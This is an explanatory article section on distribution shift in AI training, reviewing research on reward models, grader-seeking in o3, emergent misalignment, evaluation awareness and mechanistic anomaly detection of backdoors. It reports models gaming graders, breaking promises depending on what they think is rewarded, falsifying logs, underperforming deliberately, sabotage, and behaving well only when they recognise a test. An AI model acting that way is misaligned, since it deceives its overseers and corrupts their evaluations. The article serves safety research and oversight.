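Each stage of a chatbot's training has its own reference distribution, and the later ones are far narrower than the web. Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested one such model on English texts (the prompts) and pairs of summaries (the responses). They created a shift by translating the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

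The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The last two columns show how well a simple score detected the shift.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.631 | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.728 | 71.5% |
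| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.771 | 60.2% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so translating the responses removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance. Translating the prompts did much less harm. In another test, LeVine and colleagues replaced, added or deleted words at random. With mild damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was most overconfident on responses that were only somewhat unfamiliar. This is a problem because training a chatbot gradually moves its responses away from those the reward model was trained on.

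The detector combined the rewards *r*₀ and *r*₁ of the two responses into one score, which should be higher for familiar inputs:

$$s = \log\big(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\big)$$

This score is also low when both responses are bad, so two poor English summaries can look as unfamiliar as two good French ones. The score missed most of the translated material at the usual threshold. The experiment covers one small reward model, and machine translation can make a good summary worse, so the figures are weak evidence about the reward models of 2026.

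More recent work asks what a model learns from being graded. In CoinRun, running right stood in for getting the coin. In a chatbot's training, satisfying the grader can stand in for doing what the developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles and papers. For one copy, the documents stated that graders reward some feature *f* of computer code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies produce *f*:

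$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

If the copies use *f* in 80% and 30% of their programs, the gap is 50 points. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap. The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed near zero. As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to an open model that another group had trained to exploit flawed graders. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

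The late version's honesty also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, it had to promise not to use a tool it needed for the task, and whether it kept the promise depended heavily on that belief. Such a model may behave well wherever it expects grading and differently elsewhere, even if every word of the input is familiar.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one task can also change behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The broad effect did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class,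 so the flawed code alone does not explain it.

Input detection is poorly suited to this case. A request for marriage advice is OOD relative to the fine-tuning examples, but so is nearly everything else people ask a chatbot. A detector that used those examples as its reference would therefore flag almost every conversation. One that used the pretraining data would flag almost none, because such requests are ordinary there.

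Later experiments produced different results on how easily the effect arises. Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarizes the result as strong and consistent misalignment across all of the company's tests, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors. Preventing the cheating and diversifying the safety training both helped. The same article describes a 2026 reproduction by Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, using open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Their models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. Developers therefore can't yet predict from the fine-tuning data alone how far its effects will spread.

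### Evaluation awareness

Developers try to catch such problems by testing a model before they release it. A test is useful only if the model behaves roughly as it would in use, but a model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell testing from use, may behave differently. Here the model itself detects the shift between testing and use, which evaluators would prefer it were unable to do.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that such awareness had grown while o3 was learning to solve hard tasks. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how the researchers ran successive versions of the model through alignment tests, which give a model opportunities to misbehave, for example by falsifying a log or claiming to have finished an impossible programming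 task. They counted the runs in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test, as in "This looks like a test of alignment". The share rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not started calling everything an alignment test.

Counting statements gives only a lower bound, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models directly. They showed each of 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five yes-or-no questions about the origin of each. The score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model did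 better than its older ones. The scores partly reflected an incidental feature, the identity of the model that wrote the transcript, which accounted for about 11% of their variation. All the models tended to judge transcripts written by Claude as more like real use.

Answering a direct question about whether it is being tested is also different from a model raising the question unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied this difference in six open models. They averaged the differences in each model's features across 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator, to get a direction in feature space. Scores along that direction separated test questions from real messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions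 contained no sign of awareness, and the scores hardly predicted which answers did, with a rank correlation below 0.19, about what random directions gave. The scores may partly reflect style, since test questions and real messages also read differently.

Even a modest ability to recognize tests can make their results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m*_T of the situations that it takes for tests and a share *m*_R of those that it takes for real use. If it recognizes a share *a* of test cases, the evaluator measures

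$$m_{\text{measured}} = a\,m_T + (1-a)\,m_R$$

With *m*_T = 1%, *m*_R = 10% and *a* = 0.9, the evaluator measures 1.9%, while the true rate in use is 10% if the model never mistakes real use for a test. More test cases of the same kind make the estimate more precise but don't move it closer to 10%. The bias can also go the other way, because a model may misbehave more when it believes its actions have no real consequences.

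Researchers disagree about how large this effect is in practice, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. Apollo and OpenAI found that inserting or removing statements of evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning changed its rate of covert actions, but a 2026 study of open reasoning models found small effects at most. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model stated its awareness so often.

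Further training does not clearly solve this problem. On the log-falsification test, the late training version of o3 reasoned about oversight or rewards in 54.9% of runs, and the released model did so in 2.7%. The misbehaviour rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave for good reasons or only stopped writing down its thoughts about being checked. On a test of deliberate underperformance, both rates rose.

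### Looking for unusual internal reasons

If neither the input nor the output reveals a problem, a developer can examine how the model produced the output. Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether an output arose for the usual internal reasons, using as its reference a trusted set of cases in which the model worked normally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that this method could flag an action with abnormal causes even if nobody can describe those causes.

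Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models with a deliberate quirk. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, geography and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule if it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The detectors received easy questions with Alice-like names as the trusted set, and then had to separate Alice-like from Bob-like cases on harder questions with new names.

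Many of the detectors were familiar scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, applied to the models' internal activations. No detector worked across all models and tasks. One of the best, which also used unlabelled test data, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama. Detection was usually easier for arithmetic than for other subjects. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average AUROCs were all below 0.8 and often close to chance.

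In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt used the name "Alice" and every quirky one used "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. With 16 names in each group, detection improved only on modular addition and often became much worse on other tasks. Some of the earlier success had therefore come from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the network's weights *w* and track its loss ℓ on each trusted example *z*ᵢ and on the new input *x*, taking the model's original answer *ŷ* as correct. If two inputs depend on the same internal machinery, the same changes should help or harm both. The basic score is the average correlation with the *n* trusted examples:

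$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

A low score means that the trusted examples do not explain the answer. Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden rules planted in a model so that a trigger changes its output. In language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 across the types of backdoor tested. On image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, compared with 0.83 for the next best. Their evidence for OOD images is preliminary. Backdoors are also a convenient target because they are designed to leave normal behaviour unchanged and so tend to rely on separate mechanisms, whereas unwanted behaviour that a model learns in ordinary training may share mechanisms with good behaviour.

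In CoinRun, the agent runs past the coin for the same internal reasons that took it to the coin in training. Even a perfect mechanistic detector would therefore find nothing unusual if the training levels were its trusted set.

### Whether "distribution shift" is the right name

One objection is that these failures are about goals, and that calling them distribution shift makes the term too loose to explain anything. Nearly every failure after release happens in a situation that differs somehow from training. If any such difference counts, "distribution shift" covers a blurred photograph, a model that cheats its grader and a model that behaves well only when observed, which have little else in common.

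The name can also suggest the wrong remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, in which a system becomes incompetent in a new setting, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a system plans with one model that predicts the results of its actions and another that evaluates those results. Better predictions make the system more competent, but if the evaluations are biased, better predictions also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Pretraining is best at making systems robust to unfamiliar inputs, and that robustness could make goal misgeneralization worse.

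Langosco and colleagues accept the distinction but still classify goal misgeneralization as a failure of OOD generalization. They also separate it from a badly specified reward, which lets a system score well by doing something nobody wanted. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, and the agent scored poorly on it once the coin moved. They define "pursuing a goal" more precisely by comparing how well a path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed set of reactions. On a small grid, this method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that headed for the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that got lost. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger settings. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a broader definition that also applies outside reinforcement learning, but it too requires someone to say which goal the behaviour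 fits.

The reply is right that an input detector is the wrong main defence here, but the shift is still part of the explanation. The CoinRun agent looks perfect until the coin moves, and moving a few coins in training largely corrects the failure. The failure comes from ambiguity in the training and becomes visible when the distribution shifts. To call it "distribution shift", a developer has to name the variable that shifted, such as the position of the coin or the presence of a grader, and this usually requires already suspecting what the system has learned.
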